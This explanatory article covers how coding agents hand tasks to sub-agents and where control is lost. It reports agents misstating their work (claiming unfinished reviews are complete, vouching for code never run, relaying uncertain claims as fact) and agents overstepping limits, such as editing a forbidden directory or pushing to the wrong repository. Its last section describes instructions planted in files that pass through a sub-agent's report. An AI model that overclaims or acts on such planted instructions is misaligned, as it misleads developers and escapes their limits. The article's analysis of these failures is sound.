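# Delegating coding work from a coordinating agent to sub-agents: handoffs, parallel work, permissions and review

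## How a coding agent hands work to other agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits source code, runs commands and checks the results, repeating these steps until it has finished a programming task. Several coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let one agent start others and give each a part of the job. The coordinating agent, also called the main agent, parent or orchestrator in product documents, holds the user's request and divides it. A sub-agent (Anthropic writes "subagent") is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a job in a separate conversation. The coordinating agent sends a written task message, and the sub-agent returns a written report. Each transfer of work or results, in either direction, is a handoff.

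### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model receives a request and a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running shell commands. It answers with text, a tool request, or both. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool request.

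Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* (September 2026 version) describes a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. Over three turns of tool calls, the agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests. In a fourth turn, which contains only text, it reports that all three tests pass. A larger change can take dozens of tool calls.

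The harness is the software around the model. It runs tool calls, decides what goes into the model's input, applies permissions and starts sub-agents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026) uses the term for Claude Code itself, as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages its context. Two of its controls come up constantly in delegation. A permission mode decides which actions an agent may take without asking a person. A sandbox limits the files, commands and network addresses a process can reach. Both apply regardless of what text the model produces, whereas an instruction in a prompt only makes some behaviour more likely.

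The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It holds standing instructions, tool definitions, the user's messages, file contents and command output, all of which stay there from one turn to the next. One large file or noisy test run can add thousands of tokens, the word fragments used to measure text length. As the window nears its limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026 the summary keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The company advises developers to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the harness includes with every request. The user's original conditions are among the oldest text in a long session, so they are at risk even before the agent delegates any work.

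### One delegation, step by step

The following example is invented. A developer who maintains a web service asks a coding agent to add rate limiting to the service's API, which caps how many requests one client may make in a given time. The developer also tells the agent not to touch the payments directory and not to push anything. Pushing sends changes from the local copy of a Git repository to a shared server, where colleagues or an automatic deployment may pick them up. The agent first needs a list of the service's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Finding them means searching many files, so the agent delegates the search.

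In Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes it in November 2026, the delegation runs like this:

1. The coordinating agent calls a spawning tool named Agent (before version 2.1.63, Task). It picks a type of sub-agent by comparing the job with a short description of each type. For a search without edits the natural choice is Explore, a built-in type with read-only tools. The developer can also ask for a type by name.

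2. In the same call it writes the task message: find every endpoint, give the file for each, and note any limits already in place.

3. The harness opens a new conversation. This holds the sub-agent's own standing instructions, the task message and, for most types, the project's CLAUDE.md files and a snapshot of the repository's state. The developer's message is not in it, and neither are the files that the coordinating agent has already read.

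4. The sub-agent runs its own loop of searching and reading. Everything it opens fills its own context window.

5. Its final message, the one without a tool call, is the report. The harness passes that text to the coordinating agent, which carries on from there.

Anthropic told developers in November 2026 that when a sub-agent starts from an empty conversation, the coordinating agent passes it only the text of the task message. The two prohibitions therefore reach the sub-agent only if the coordinating agent repeats them or a project file already contains them. The sub-agent returns only its final message, which the coordinating agent may condense further in its answer to the developer.

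The rest of the sub-agent's work remains in its transcript, which Claude Code stores in a separate file for 30 days by default as of November 2026. The coordinating agent can send most finished sub-agents another message, which restarts them with their history intact. The Explore sub-agent, however, runs once and cannot resume.

### Forms of delegation

A fork is a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation instead of an empty one. In the example, a fork would see the developer's own words, including both prohibitions, unless the harness had already summarised that part of the conversation. A fork also shares its parent's model, tools and standing instructions. Because its input begins with the same text as its parent's, the model provider can reuse processing it has already done, and Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent when the task needs the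 same context. However, the fork also inherits the conversation's dead ends and mistaken assumptions. As of November 2026, Claude Code lets the model start forks on its own initiative by default. This became the default for interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.232 and for other sessions in version 2.1.302.

A sub-agent can run in the foreground, which blocks the coordinating agent's conversation until the sub-agent reports, or in the background while the conversation continues. As of November 2026, Claude Code's main conversation starts sub-agents in the background by default. The spawning call then returns immediately with a status that means only that the sub-agent has launched, and the report arrives in a later turn. In programs built on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for putting the same loop into other software, the model can wait when its next action depends on the report. It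 can't wait in an interactive terminal session unless the developer turns off the setting that allows forks or disables background tasks.

Running sub-agents in the background allows fan-out, where several sub-agents work at the same time. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that when one agent requests several tool calls in a single turn, the harness runs file edits and shell commands one after another to avoid conflicts. This safeguard does not cover two sub-agents editing at once. The usual protection is a worktree, a separate working copy of a Git repository in which one agent can edit without changing another's files.

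Sub-agents may delegate in turn. The nesting depth is the number of layers of sub-agents below the coordinating agent. In March 2026 Anthropic told developers that sub-agents could not start their own sub-agents. By November Claude Code allowed three layers by default. Anthropic's example of a good use of nesting is a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. By default each layer reports to the one above, so a discovery at the third layer passes through three reports to reach the coordinating agent, and each report may leave out a detail.

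In all these forms the coordinating agent decides, turn by turn, what to start next, but it has less control in a peer team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* (October 2026) describes a lead session and several teammates, each a full session, that message one another directly and can claim jobs from a shared task list. The feature was then experimental and off by default. Turning it on also changes ordinary delegation. When the model names a new sub-agent, which it may do unprompted, the harness usually launches a teammate instead, without asking the developer. The two arrangements already overlapped, since named sub-agents could by then message each other too.

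In a workflow, the model first writes a script, which the harness then runs. The script determines which sub-agents start, in what order, and what happens to their results, so the model doesn't decide these things while the job runs. In October 2026, Anthropic described the difference between this and letting the model plan as it goes as "who holds the plan". Intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters the coordinating agent's context. A developer can also read the script before it runs and run it again later, which isn't possible when the model plans as it goes.

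### Reasons to delegate

A coordinating agent most often delegates work to keep bulky output out of the main conversation. A test run may print thousands of lines when the coordinating agent needs only five. If a sub-agent runs the tests and reports only the failures, only those five lines are added to the main context. Anthropic notes (November 2026) that many sub-agents returning detailed reports can still fill the main context window, and that each sub-agent also uses tokens of its own while it works.

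A coordinating agent fans out work to sub-agents to save time. If three independent checks take two, three and seven minutes, one agent needs twelve minutes to do them in sequence, while three sub-agents need about seven, plus the time for the handoffs. Fan-out saves no time when tasks must wait for each other's results. Anthropic has grown more careful about how it describes the speedup. In March 2026 it promised that parallel sub-agents would cut a code review "from minutes to seconds". In November it used the same example in its developer guide, but said more plainly that parallel tasks finish in the time of the slowest one.

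Delegation also lets a developer restrict the tools available for each part of the work. A sub-agent that only has to survey code can run without any editing tool. In November 2026, Claude Code left any tool missing from a sub-agent's tool list out of its session, so no permission prompt appeared that someone could approve by mistake. A developer can also give an individual sub-agent specialised instructions or a cheaper model.

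An agent that has just written code still has all the reasoning behind it in context, while a reviewer that starts with an empty context does not. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, an undated guide that was online in August 2026, recommends such a reviewer for checking work before a commit, because it does not inherit the conversation's blind spots. A fork is unsuitable for this because it inherits all of them. But a reviewer that has never received the rule about the payments directory has no reason to object to a tidy, well-tested change there.

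The same guide advises against delegating small fixes, edits to a single file, and sequences where each step needs the full output of the previous one. It suggests delegating when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces, though these numbers are only the vendor's rules of thumb.

### The rate-limiting job in four parts

In the invented example, the coordinating agent uses four sub-agents. The first surveys the endpoints. The second writes the limiter, the module that counts requests and refuses those above the cap. The third changes the handlers, the functions that answer requests at each endpoint, so that they call the limiter. The fourth writes tests. The first two can work in parallel because neither needs the other's output, but the third needs the output of both. The fourth can start once it is settled how other code will call the limiter,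 so at most two or three sub-agents are busy at the same time.

The two prohibitions affect some of the four parts more than others. Suppose the survey finds several endpoints inside the payments directory. Reading those files is probably fine, though "touched" leaves room for doubt. The sub-agent that changes the handlers is much more likely to break the rule, because if its task is to add the limiter to every endpoint on the list, it would have to edit files in the forbidden directory. The test writer could end up working there too if the project keeps its tests beside the code.

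The ban on pushing applies to any sub-agent that can run shell commands, and following a normal routine can easily break it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* (September 2026) describes a packaged command, /batch, that splits a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents. Each sub-agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, which ordinarily requires pushing a branch first. A coordinating agent that followed this pattern would therefore violate the developer's instruction. At this stage, both prohibitions are only sentences in a conversation, and the harness won't enforce them until someone turns them into permission rules.

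Control over the job can be lost at these points:

- The coordinating agent can leave a prohibition out of a task message, and the sub-agent then works without it.
- A report can be wrong or incomplete, and the coordinating agent has nothing else to go on unless it inspects the files.
- Sub-agents that edit at the same time can overwrite each other's work, or produce changes that fit together in Git and fail when the program runs.
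- A sub-agent can hold more authority than its part requires, unless the harness applies attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may be narrowed but never widened.
- The developer can accept a combined change that no person has read in full.
- Agents that start further agents can multiply both spending and actions before anyone steps in.

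## What gets lost in the task message

A fresh sub-agent (any sub-agent that is not a fork) works only from the task message and what the harness adds, which varies by sub-agent type.

### What a fresh sub-agent starts with

In November 2026, Anthropic listed what Claude Code puts in a sub-agent's context window at the start. Two built-in types, Explore (for code search) and Plan (for research before planning), get less context than the others, which keeps them fast and cheap.

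| | Most fresh sub-agents | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation with the developer | No | No | Yes |
| Files the coordinating agent has read | No | No | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Their own | Their own | The parent's |
| CLAUDE.md files | Yes, unless the sub-agent's definition omits them | No | Yes |
| Snapshot of the Git repository | Yes | No | The parent's |
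| Skills (packaged instructions for a recurring job) | Only those the definition names | None | Those already in the conversation |
| Notes the main agent saved in earlier sessions | No | No | Yes |

A sub-agent can reopen the missing files itself, but it can learn what the developer said only from the task message. Even if a developer picks a sub-agent by typing @ and its name, the message goes to the coordinating agent, which writes a task message based on it. If a rule must reach a sub-agent, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory", Anthropic advises restating it when asking for the delegation. That makes the rule more prominent, but the coordinating agent still has to include it in the task message.

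Anthropic keeps CLAUDE.md from Explore and Plan on the reasoning that most rules need not reach them, since the coordinating agent still has those files when it reads the results. This makes sense for rules about editing, because neither type can edit, but it works less well for rules about the search itself. If CLAUDE.md lists a directory as retired code, an Explore sub-agent won't see that, and its list of endpoints may include retired ones. However, a CLAUDE.md file inside a subdirectory does load when Explore or Plan works with files there, so a note in the payments directory would reach the survey sub-agent once it started reading there.

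### Cognition's argument against splitting the work

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay published in June 2025 by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues that gaps like these are a reason not to divide work among agents at all. Yan set out two principles. The first is to share context, including "full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of what an agent read, did and wrote. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results. Yan advised ruling out by default any design that breaks either principle.

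The essay's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A coordinating agent asks one sub-agent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game asset or move like the one in Flappy Bird. The coordinating agent then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding of the task.

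Yan thought that copying the original request into both task messages was too weak a fix for real work. By the time an agent delegates, the conversation has usually run over several turns and the agent has called tools to decide how to split the job. Any detail from those steps may change what the subtask means. Even if both sub-agents receive everything that came before, they can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles. This can happen without either sub-agent misreading anything, because each has to choose a style when nobody has chosen one beforehand.

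Yan preferred a single agent working through the job in one thread. For jobs too long for one context window, Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, but acknowledged that this is hard to get right. It also has the same problem as a task message, because the summariser has to guess what will matter later.

The essay rests on Cognition's experience and gives no failure rates. Its most concrete evidence is a practice from 2024, when many models were bad at editing code. Tool makers had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both steps.

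Products have since moved towards what Yan warned about. In June 2025 Yan wrote approvingly that Claude Code's sub-agents never worked in parallel with the main agent and usually only answered questions. By November 2026 the sub-agents ran in the background by default and many could edit. Cognition also revised its advice in 2026. Better models weaken part of the argument, since a better coordinating agent should write better task messages, but even a very capable sub-agent can't follow a rule it never received.

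### Facts, reasons and prohibitions

The damage from missing context depends on what is missing, though Yan treats context as one thing. Suppose the task message in the rate-limiting job leaves out the name of the limiter function. The sub-agent searches for the name and finds it, which uses some time and tokens. If it guesses wrong, a test will probably fail.

A missing reason is harder to repair. Suppose the coordinating agent decided to count requests by API key, the string that identifies a customer's program, because whole offices often share one network address. The rate limiter takes a key as its argument, but the code doesn't include the reason. One endpoint accepts requests without a key, so the sub-agent writing its handler passes the network address instead. The tests pass, but one busy user can now lock out everyone else in the same office.

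If the task message leaves out a prohibition, the sub-agent may find no trace of it in the code. The payments directory looks like any other, and the developer's rule against changing it exists only in a conversation the sub-agent can't read. A sub-agent can recover a missing fact by searching thoroughly, but here a thorough search makes the problem worse because it finds more payment handlers to change.

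The omission can easily happen in a message that looks competent. Suppose the survey has returned 23 endpoints, four of them in the payments directory, and the coordinating agent writes this to the handler sub-agent:

> Add a call to check_limit() at the start of every endpoint handler in the list below. Import it from lib/limiter. Run the test suite afterwards and fix anything that breaks. Report which files you changed.

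The message gives the function, its location, the scope and a check, all of which describe what to do. The payments rule is missing because it is not a step in the work. The attached list even points to the forbidden directory. The sub-agent edits 23 handlers, the tests pass, and it truthfully reports that the task is complete.

Deleting the four payment endpoints from the list would help but not be enough. If a payments test calls one of the other endpoints and now hits the cap, the sub-agent may still go into the payments directory because it was told to "fix anything that breaks". Only a sentence stating the rule covers both cases. The weak repair that Yan dismissed, copying the developer's original request into the task message, would have worked well here. It would have included both prohibitions and added perhaps fifty words. It would not have included the reason for counting by API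 key, or any rule, that the developer gave only after the original request.

### Forks, full briefs and resumed sub-agents

Of the available remedies, a fork comes closest to the full traces Yan calls for, because it inherits the conversation so far. But it doesn't receive anything added to its parent's conversation or to other forks after it starts. Two forks working in parallel can therefore make conflicting decisions, so the mismatched bird and background could still occur. Anthropic recommends forks for trying several approaches from the same starting point, where the results are meant to differ.

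A fork also carries the whole conversation into each of its turns. Reusing the provider's cached processing keeps the cost low. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents delegate, lists a price for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 of $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, against $2 for uncached input. At that price, a fork of a 100,000-token conversation costs two cents per turn before it reads anything new, or 60 cents over 30 turns if every turn hits the cache. That is worth paying when the job needs most of the conversation, but not when it needs only three files and a rule. The developer can't run a fork on a cheaper model.

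A fork makes a poor reviewer, and Claude Code may start one unprompted. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, therefore recommends naming the reviewer with @ so that the intended sub-agent runs.

The coordinating agent can instead write a self-contained task message that a reader with no other knowledge of the job could follow. To do this, it has to know in advance what will matter, and Yan's objection fully applies here. The agent can list facts and prohibitions, but choosing which reasons to include is harder because it can't foresee which past decision the sub-agent will run into.

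A brief can prevent conflicts between parallel sub-agents better than a fork, though, because the coordinating agent can settle shared decisions first and give every sub-agent the same text. The model plans that Ding and colleagues wrote for their benchmark do this. In one task, five sub-agents each read one research paper. The coordinating agent must first fix a table of the five papers, then put the relevant paper's identifier and exact title in each task message, not just a label such as "paper row 3". Afterwards, one sub-agent builds a spreadsheet and another builds slides, both from the same fixed data, which neither may recompute. For rate limiting, the coordinating agent would similarly settle the limiter's function name, its arguments and the response to a refused request before anyone starts on the handlers or the tests.

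The coordinating agent can also resume a sub-agent that already knows the matter. The one that wrote the limiter has the design in its history, so it could change the handlers without rediscovering anything. Resuming has several costs:

- One sub-agent doing two parts does them one after the other, so the job loses any parallel work between those parts.
- The history fills the sub-agent's context window, and the harness will eventually summarise it there too.
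- Files may have changed since the sub-agent last read them.
- Explore and Plan sub-agents can't resume, so the survey's knowledge survives only in its report. A coordinating agent that expects follow-up questions has to choose another type from the start.

A resumed sub-agent keeps its history of the job, but it still hasn't seen the developer's message. If its first task message left out the payments rule, the rule is missing from that history too. The coordinating agent can send the correction at any time, even while the sub-agent is working, once it notices the omission. A developer who is watching can also open the sub-agent's transcript and type in the rule.

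### A rule passed down through several layers

Each further layer of sub-agents adds another task message and another chance to drop the rule. Suppose every agent that has received a rule includes it in the next task message with probability 0.9. With three layers below the coordinating agent, which Claude Code allows by default, the rule has to survive three handoffs:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

So the rule reaches the third layer with probability 0.73. The rate-limiting job has two prohibitions, and if agents omit them independently, both reach the third layer with probability 0.53. For a single rule to reach the third layer with probability 0.95, each handoff would have to preserve it about 98.3% of the time.

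The 0.9 is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic. The true rate surely varies with the model, the length of the conversation and the wording of the rule, and the handoffs are unlikely to be independent. For example, an agent that writes four task messages in one turn will probably put the rule in all of them or in none. But the calculation correctly assumes that once one layer has dropped the rule, the layers below can't restore it from their task messages.

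Rewording an instruction can do the same damage as omitting it. "Do not touch the payments directory" may become "avoid changes to payment logic" and then, one layer down, "do not alter how payments are calculated". Adding a limiter call in that directory would break the developer's rule but comply with the last version. Agents can easily guard against this by quoting the developer word for word.

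A better defence is to give the rule to each sub-agent directly instead of relying on agents to pass it on. Claude Code loads the project's CLAUDE.md files for most sub-agent types at every layer, so the rule can go there. The drawback is that a rule meant for one job keeps applying to later jobs until somebody removes it. When a script runs Claude Code without an interactive session, the developer can use `--append-subagent-system-prompt`, which adds the same text to the standing instructions of every sub-agent, including nested ones but excluding forks. Both methods deliver the text of a rule, but enforcing it still takes a permission rule or a sandbox.

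### What studies of failing agent teams have measured

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the failure taxonomy that many later papers use. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers analysed more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and drew their categories from the traces instead of a fixed list. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: specification issues (41.77%), misalignment between agents (36.94%) and task verification (21.30%). These percentages are shares of the failures and don't measure how often the systems failed. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a larger dataset uses the same taxonomy and contains 1,642 traces that a language model labelled.

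The 37% of failures attributed to misalignment between agents includes much more than poor handoffs. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the group also covers conversations that restart, agents that wander off the task and agents that ignore what others tell them. The payments case would be hard to classify. The handler sub-agent obeyed its task message, but the system as a whole disobeyed the developer. An annotator could classify this as a disobeyed specification or as withheld information, which belongs to the misalignment group. We therefore can't tell from the published shares how many failures began with an incomplete task message.

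The systems also differ from today's products. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), a failure taxonomy for agents that keep private information from one another, notes that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of their types of failure, such as a lost conversation history, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. The newer taxonomy adds "scope distortion" during delegation and treats it as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. Claude Code's sub-agents fall between the two settings because they have separate contexts but usually share the same files and user.

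The taxonomy is also from 2025, so its models are older than any a developer would now choose. But Cemri and colleagues argue, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better base models won't be enough to fix the problem, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured.

MS-Eval partly tests that prediction on eight models from 2026. Ding and colleagues took 166 office and research tasks, such as managing courses or building reports from a data warehouse, and marked 89 as worth delegating and 77 as better done by one agent. Each model did the tasks alone and then with specialised sub-agents available. Under-delegation is the share of the 89 tasks in which the model used no sub-agent, not counting sub-agents that only plan. Over-delegation is the share of the other 77 in which it used one.

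| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Change in success rate with sub-agents available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +10.2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −21.7 |

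The ranking deserves some caution. The researchers built the test on Kimi Code, a coding tool from Kimi's maker. They ran each model at its default reasoning effort, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and maximum for Kimi K3 and both GLM models. "Over-delegation" depends on the researchers' judgment of which tasks warranted a sub-agent. Some of the gains also didn't come from sub-agents. MiniMax M3 solved 26 tasks that it had failed when working alone, and the researchers credit 24 of those successes to the coordinating agent's own work.

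In 124 cases, a model that had succeeded alone failed when it had sub-agents available. The researchers trace over half of these failures to bad or unchecked results that passed from one agent to the next. In one GPT-5.6 Sol run, an analyst sub-agent took only a few steps and returned a thin summary. The summary did harm once it was passed down to the sub-agents that built the spreadsheet and wrote the email, because they relied on it.

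MS-Eval's harness already included an instruction for every coordinating agent to write self-contained task messages with the reasons, background, explicit limits and acceptance criteria. This general instruction was not enough to prevent the failures, though the benchmark has no runs without it and so can't show how much it helped. A correct division of labour was not enough either. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a ready-made plan of which sub-agent should do what, its delegations closely matched the plan, but its success rate on the tasks it delegated was still only about the same as when it worked alone.

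MS-Eval is good evidence that 2026 models still misjudge when to delegate and still build on bad handoffs. But its tasks are not coding tasks, its agents had no user to consult, and it doesn't measure whether agents pass on prohibitions when they hand off work. The 0.9 in the calculation above is therefore still a guess.

### What to put in the brief

Soldani lists what every task message to a sub-agent should contain: the exact question, the permitted sources, the permitted tools and actions, the return format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list is a practitioner's advice without a trial behind it. It also has no separate place for prohibitions or for reasons, though the instruction that Ding and colleagues gave their coordinating agents asks for both. Prohibitions deserve their own line, since permission to "edit handlers" doesn't tell a sub-agent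 which handlers are off limits. A better message to the handler sub-agent would cover these points:

- Question or task: add a check_limit() call to the 19 listed handlers. The limiter counts by API key because whole offices share network addresses.
- Files: the 19 handler files, plus lib/limiter for reference only.
- Allowed actions: edit those handlers and run the test suite.
- Prohibitions, in the developer's words: do not touch the payments directory, and do not push anything. This also applies when a failing test seems to require it. Copy both rules into any task message you write.
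- Return format: a list of changed files, a list of endpoints left unchanged with the reason for each, and the test output for any failure.
- Test of completion: all 19 handlers call the limiter, the test suite passes, and Git shows no changed files outside the list.
- When to stop and ask: if an endpoint has no API key, or if the job seems to need a change in a file that is not on the list.

Fresh sub-agents in Claude Code don't have the tool for asking the developer questions. The task message should therefore tell a sub-agent that has a question to end its run and include the question in its report. The coordinating agent can then ask the developer and resume the same sub-agent with the answer.

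## What the coordinating agent learns from a report

Suppose the test-writing sub-agent in the rate-limiting job reports, "Added 14 tests for the limiter. All tests pass." If the coordinating agent had run those tests itself, it would have the output in its context window, including any warnings and skipped tests. Instead it has one sentence about the output. It could read the sub-agent's transcript on disk, but that would add the detail that delegation keeps out of the main conversation, so it usually relies on the report.

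In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues measured how often such statements go beyond the record. They compared a sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. These agents were reporting to developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate for sub-agents reporting to a coordinating agent could be higher or lower. Yang and colleagues leave that question to later research.

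### How a report misleads

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had usually done real work. For example, one merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's fork.

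Agents sometimes vouch for code they never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, lists nine final reports that the record doesn't support, and all nine claim completion. Six come from tasks where the agent built something new, and in four of those, the final version of the code had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, described how its final program behaved on two test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another 21 reports, agents admitted partial completion or failure, and none of those reports conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a coordinating agent should focus its checks on claims of success.

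An agent can also run a real check and infer too much from it. In one SWE-chat session, a plugin hung when its host program started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the host. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would now start normally. The plugin hung again on the next attempt. In the rate-limiting job, the handler sub-agent might see the project build without errors and report that every endpoint now enforces the cap, although the build shows only that the code compiles.

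Uncertainty can be lost in a handoff. In another session, an audio program played nothing, and a sub-agent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the coordinating agent told the user as fact that this component carried no audio, although nobody had isolated the cause. The original report can also leave out the uncertainty. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

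Two sub-agents may send contradictory reports. For example, the limiter sub-agent may report that the whole test suite passes, while the handler sub-agent, finishing later, reports three failures. Both may be right about the code as it stood when they ran the tests, or one may be wrong. The coordinating agent can't tell which from the text alone, and it may favour the more confident report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether language models could spot runs in which an agent had claimed success but failed. On one benchmark, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the models relied on confident closing language. A contradiction at least shows that something needs checking, but if two sub-agents make the same wrong assumption, their reports will agree and the coordinating agent will have no obvious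 reason to look further.

### Incomplete reviews that look complete

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. The researchers gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a 100-file billing service. The material fitted into every model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

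In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those runs, the final response was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (53%) or didn't mention the unread files (27%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%.

The researchers then ran six of the models again, with 600 runs in which they prohibited sub-agents and 600 in which they required them.

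| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read, at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that sub-agents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. This is true of the incomplete reviews, which are less likely to come with a warning when the agent delegates. One possible reason is that the coordinating agent doesn't know which files its sub-agents skipped, though the experiment can't separate this from other causes. The last row, which follows from the two above it, shows that a developer would still receive fewer misleading reviews overall with delegation, because more of the reviews are complete.

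Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to everyday tasks. Newer models may also do better. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Anthropic models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Smyth and colleagues didn't test that model, but among those they did test, the more capable models in a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

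### Waiting, notification and polling

A foreground sub-agent's report arrives as the result of the tool call, and a background sub-agent's report arrives in a later notification. The coordinating agent can also poll, or check a sub-agent's progress before any notification arrives.

A returned result or notification means that the sub-agent has stopped, which is not the same as having finished the job. Anthropic described several such cases in November 2026:

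- A sub-agent can reach a limit on its number of turns. Claude Code then returns its output marked as partial, a mark that versions before 2.1.246 did not add.
- A server error or usage limit can end the run. If a server error or rate limit cuts off a foreground sub-agent that has already written some text, the harness returns the text with a note that the sub-agent didn't finish. It marks a background sub-agent as failed and passes on the error and the last output.
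- A sub-agent can end its turn while a shell command that it started is still running. When the command ends, the harness notifies the sub-agent. If the command was a long test run, the report may predate the result.
- In sessions without an interactive terminal, a developer can turn off the setting that allows forks. A sub-agent then doesn't wait for background sub-agents of its own. If one of them outlasts it, the late report goes to the main conversation.

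The harness can mark only interruptions it detects. If a sub-agent reads 60 of 100 files and writes a confident summary, the harness treats the summary as an ordinary final message and passes it on unmarked.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session on a .NET codebase in which the coordinating agent launched four sub-agents at once to restructure part of a program. Three of them took about twelve, five and a half, and seven minutes, so running them in parallel took about twelve minutes instead of nearly 25 in sequence. The fourth was still running when Garg stopped to examine the session.

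During the wait, the coordinating agent suggested checking on the others, and Garg agreed. The tool returned a sub-agent's entire raw transcript instead of a short status, with tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. A second check did the same. Both transcripts stayed in the coordinating agent's context for later turns.

The direct cost of this was probably small. If the two transcripts came to 60,000 tokens, keeping them in context would cost about one cent per turn at the cached price for Claude Sonnet 5 given earlier. Garg's main concern is that the more irrelevant text a model has in its context, the harder it is for the model to pick out what matters, even when the window has plenty of room. In the rate-limiting job, adding a transcript to the conversation would make the developer's two prohibitions harder to pick out, and the harness would summarise those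 instructions sooner.

When Garg asked the coordinating agent to critique its own delegation, the agent ranked the status checks as more wasteful than the work that the four sub-agents had duplicated. Garg doesn't treat that ranking as established, because the agent was describing its own mistake and Garg had no token count for each call, but does vouch for the timings and the transcript dumps. That distinction seems right, because a self-critique is another report with the same weaknesses as the rest, useful mainly for identifying things that a person can check. This one also covers a single session, so it can't show how often status checks go wrong.

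Garg added a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md not to poll when existing information can answer the question, and never to fetch a full transcript to answer a small question. By November 2026, Anthropic's guide said that if the developer asks about progress before the sub-agent finishes, Claude answers that it is still running.

### Instructions that arrive inside a report

A sub-agent may read files, web pages or command output that the developer has never seen. Some of that text may contain instructions to AI agents, either planted or written for another purpose. If the sub-agent copies them into its report, they enter the same context window as the developer's request, and the coordinating agent may act on them. The coordinating agent often has more authority than the sub-agent. For example, an Explore sub-agent can't edit anything, so an instruction to change a file does little harm there,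 but the agent that reads its report can edit files and may be able to push commits.

A false approval can also happen without an attacker. A sub-agent might misread an old comment in the code and report that the developer has approved changes to the payments directory.

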